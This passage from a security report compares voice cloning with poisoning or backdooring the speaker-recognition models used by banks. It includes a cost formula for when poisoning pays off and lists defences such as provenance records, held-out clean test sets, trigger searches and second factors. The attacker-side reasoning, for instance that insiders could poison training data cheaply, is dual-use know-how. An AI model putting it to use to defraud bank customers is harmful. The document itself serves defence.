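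After the withdrawals, customers may have to enrol again, because old voiceprints usually do not work in a new supplier's network. A fraudster who knows enough about a customer could try to enrol first, so a bank should require strong proof of identity for a replacement voiceprint, even from customers who have used the old system for years.

### One victim or many

To clone a voice, an attacker needs a recording of the victim but no access to the bank's system. Cox used five minutes of speech, and Kamel and colleagues say that a few seconds can now be enough. Il Post notes that recordings of prominent people are easy to find in interviews, conference talks and company videos. Many ordinary customers have less speech online, but an attacker could record a sample during a short phone call.

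To poison a system, an attacker must influence data or a model that the bank or its supplier will use. The attacker may wait months for an update and never learn whether anyone used the data. Kamel and colleagues rate data poisoning as low in practical feasibility and deepfakes as high. They also note that poisoning designed for one kind of network often fails on another, while a clone imitates the customer's voice whatever network the bank uses.

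In return, a successful backdoor could open many accounts. Let $c$ be the cost of obtaining and cloning one customer's voice, $F$ the cost of preparing and publishing a poisoned dataset, and $u$ the chance that it gets into the bank's system. On average, an attacker has to spend $F/u$ to succeed once. If both methods are equally likely to open an account and each call costs the same, poisoning is cheaper only when the number of accounts attacked is

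$$n>\frac{F}{u\,c}$$

Suppose the dataset costs €20,000 and each clone costs €10. If the bank is certain to use the data, poisoning is cheaper above 2,000 accounts. If the chance is only 1%, the attacker would have to target more than 200,000 accounts for poisoning to be cheaper. These prices are invented, but they show why the route into the system matters. For an employee of the data supplier, $F$ may be small and $u$ close to one, so poisoning could be attractive. An outsider who wants money from a few rich customers would be much better off with clones.

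Attacking thousands of accounts would also attract attention. A bank can detect one artificial voice being used for a hundred customers by comparing the callers' embeddings, whereas clones of those customers' voices would each sound like a different person. MasterKey's recording still worked over a telephone line in the researchers' tests, but the formula leaves out the chance that a bank would notice the recording and block it after the first few thefts.

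A fraudster can also combine voice cloning with manipulation of training data. Someone with a good clone and some influence over the training data might gain more by weakening the spoofing detector than by planting a backdoor in the speaker network. No experiment described in this report has tested this combination on a complete bank system.

None of the incidents that Kamel and colleagues name involved poisoned training data. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because banks publish little and a backdoor hardly affects ordinary error rates. A bank that investigated a theft might also find only a recording that matched the customer, and blame cloning. But since cloning is much easier than poisoning, a bank can reasonably focus most of its effort on cloning first.

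### Safeguards before and after an update

An operator can start by recording where every dataset and pre-trained model came from, when it arrived and which versions of the system used it. A digital fingerprint of each file would show any later changes. If a supplier turns out to be unreliable, the operator can find the affected networks and retrain them without that supplier's data. These records do not detect poisoned data, but without them the operator may have to discard everything.

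Most methods for detecting poison need some data known to be clean, and Kamel and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee this for huge web collections. A bank, unlike a web scraper, can record a modest test set itself, with people whose identity it has checked. It should keep this set away from suppliers and never use it for training. Kamel and colleagues propose a research goal of detecting correctly labelled poison at a rate of 0.5% without raising false rejections by more than one percentage point. Operators should not assume any existing filter can do this.

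After each update, the operator should measure errors separately for different languages, accents, ages and kinds of telephone line. By the earlier formula, showing that one group's false acceptance rate is below one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent impostor trials without an error, so ten groups would need 300,000. Comparing 250 people with one another gives 31,125 pairs, but these are not independent, because one person with an easily matched voice appears in 249 of them. For small groups, the operator may have to admit that the rate is unknown and require more proof of identity from those callers.

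NIST requires a fixed threshold and considers it unfeasible to set a different one for each demographic group. If the system accepts too many impostors in one group, the operator has to raise the threshold for all customers, and more of the genuine callers fail the check.

The operator can reuse the same test recordings after altering them, for example by adding tones, clicks or background noise, changing the speed, or introducing small delays. The operator should run the altered recordings through the old and the new network and look for alterations that suddenly make many speakers match the same voiceprint, or make one speaker match many. A clean result does not prove that the network is safe, because an unknown trigger may not be among the alterations. The comparison is still worthwhile because it takes little work and also finds accidental faults.

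Enrolment records need their own protection, since an attacker who replaces half of a customer's recordings may be able to log in with an ordinary voice. The operator can restrict who may change the audio, log every change and notify the customer through another channel. Storing less audio also helps. NIST lets a service use login recordings to update a biometric reference but requires it to erase the recordings immediately afterwards, so they cannot be kept for rebuilding voiceprints after a network update. A bank that saves only the original enrolment recordings has less to protect, but its rebuilt voiceprints will not reflect later changes in the customer's voice.

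Limits on attempts should apply across accounts as well as within them. A lock after five failures stops someone who tries 20 tones on one account, but not someone who tries one recording once on each of 10,000 accounts. To detect the second attacker, the service has to count attempts by phone number, device and voice similarity. Voice similarity will sometimes flag relatives, or a carer who calls for several people, so a match is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

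The most useful safeguard is a second factor that does not depend on the voice. Suppose half of all clones pass the voice check and a fraudster can get the second factor for one customer in 100. If the two are independent, about one attack in 200 succeeds. But a thief with a customer's unlocked phone may have both the second factor and plenty of recorded speech, in which case the two are not independent and the calculation no longer holds.

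The kind of second factor also matters. NIST restricts using the public telephone network to deliver login codes, and it does not count codes that people type in as resistant to phishing, because a fraudster can ask for the code and pass it on. Approval in a banking app with a secret key stored on the phone is safer if the app shows the recipient and the amount, because the customer then confirms a particular payment and not just a login. For large transfers ordered by staff, as at Fideuram, a second person should check the request with its supposed author through a separate channel.

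McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are adding continuous fraud detection during calls. This could catch a caller who switches to a cloned voice after logging in.

### What a matching voice is still worth

The best argument for keeping voice checks is that the alternatives on the telephone are often bad. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, told KQED that criminals can already get people's Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers. Knowing these details therefore does little to prove a caller's identity. Lee also played down the danger of cloning. Voice checks are also quick. Kamel and colleagues report that about 81% of users appreciate the convenience, although 60–70% worry about misuse of their data or security breaches.

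How much a voice check adds depends on how many fraudsters use clones. Suppose it accepts 97% of genuine customers, 1% of fraudsters who use their own voices and 50% of those who use clones:

| Share of fraudsters with clones | Fraudulent calls that match | Match: how many times likelier from a genuine caller | Mismatch: how many times likelier from a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 16 | 31 |
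| 50% | 25.5% | 3.8 | 25 |
| 90% | 45.1% | 2.2 | 18 |

As cloning spreads, a match soon becomes weak evidence that the caller is genuine, but a mismatch remains a useful warning. This is a reason for banks to use voice checks to decide when to ask for more proof, rather than to grant access to the account. A mismatch alone should not block a caller, because if one call in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 98% of the mismatches in the last row come from genuine customers, who may have a cold or a bad line.

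The warning would also be much less useful if clones improved. If 95% of clones passed the check and 90% of fraudsters used them, a mismatch would be only about five times as likely from a fraudster as from a genuine customer, and a match would be almost no evidence that the caller was genuine.

Some people think banks should stop using voice checks now. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "crazy" that some institutions still accept a voiceprint as authorisation to move large sums, according to Fortune (2025). He said, "AI has fully defeated that." The public tests do not show that AI has fully defeated voice checks, and Lloyds' system rejected Cox's first attempts. But a bank can have good reason to stop relying on voice alone even if some clones fail. After the Lloyds test, the security executive Rachel Tobac urged organisations to switch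 to a method such as multi-factor authentication, according to IAPP's *Reporter hacks into own bank account using AI-generated voice recording* (2023).

Customers cannot replace a cloned voice the way they can replace a stolen password. Banks that store voiceprints also have legal duties under privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Kamel and colleagues report that European regulators doubt whether voice alone meets the standard for strong customer authentication in payments. An employee who sees that a caller has passed the voice check may also ask fewer questions.

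A bank whose customers nearly all use a secure app has a strong case for dropping voice checks. The app already provides better proof of identity, and the bank would no longer have to maintain a speaker network, a spoofing detector and the training data for both. The choice is harder for a bank with many customers who have only a landline, because replacing voice checks with questions about addresses and birthdays may make fraud easier. Such a bank could keep voice checks as a warning signal and limit what a caller can do by telephone until the customer has confirmed the request by letter, at a branch or with a separate security device.
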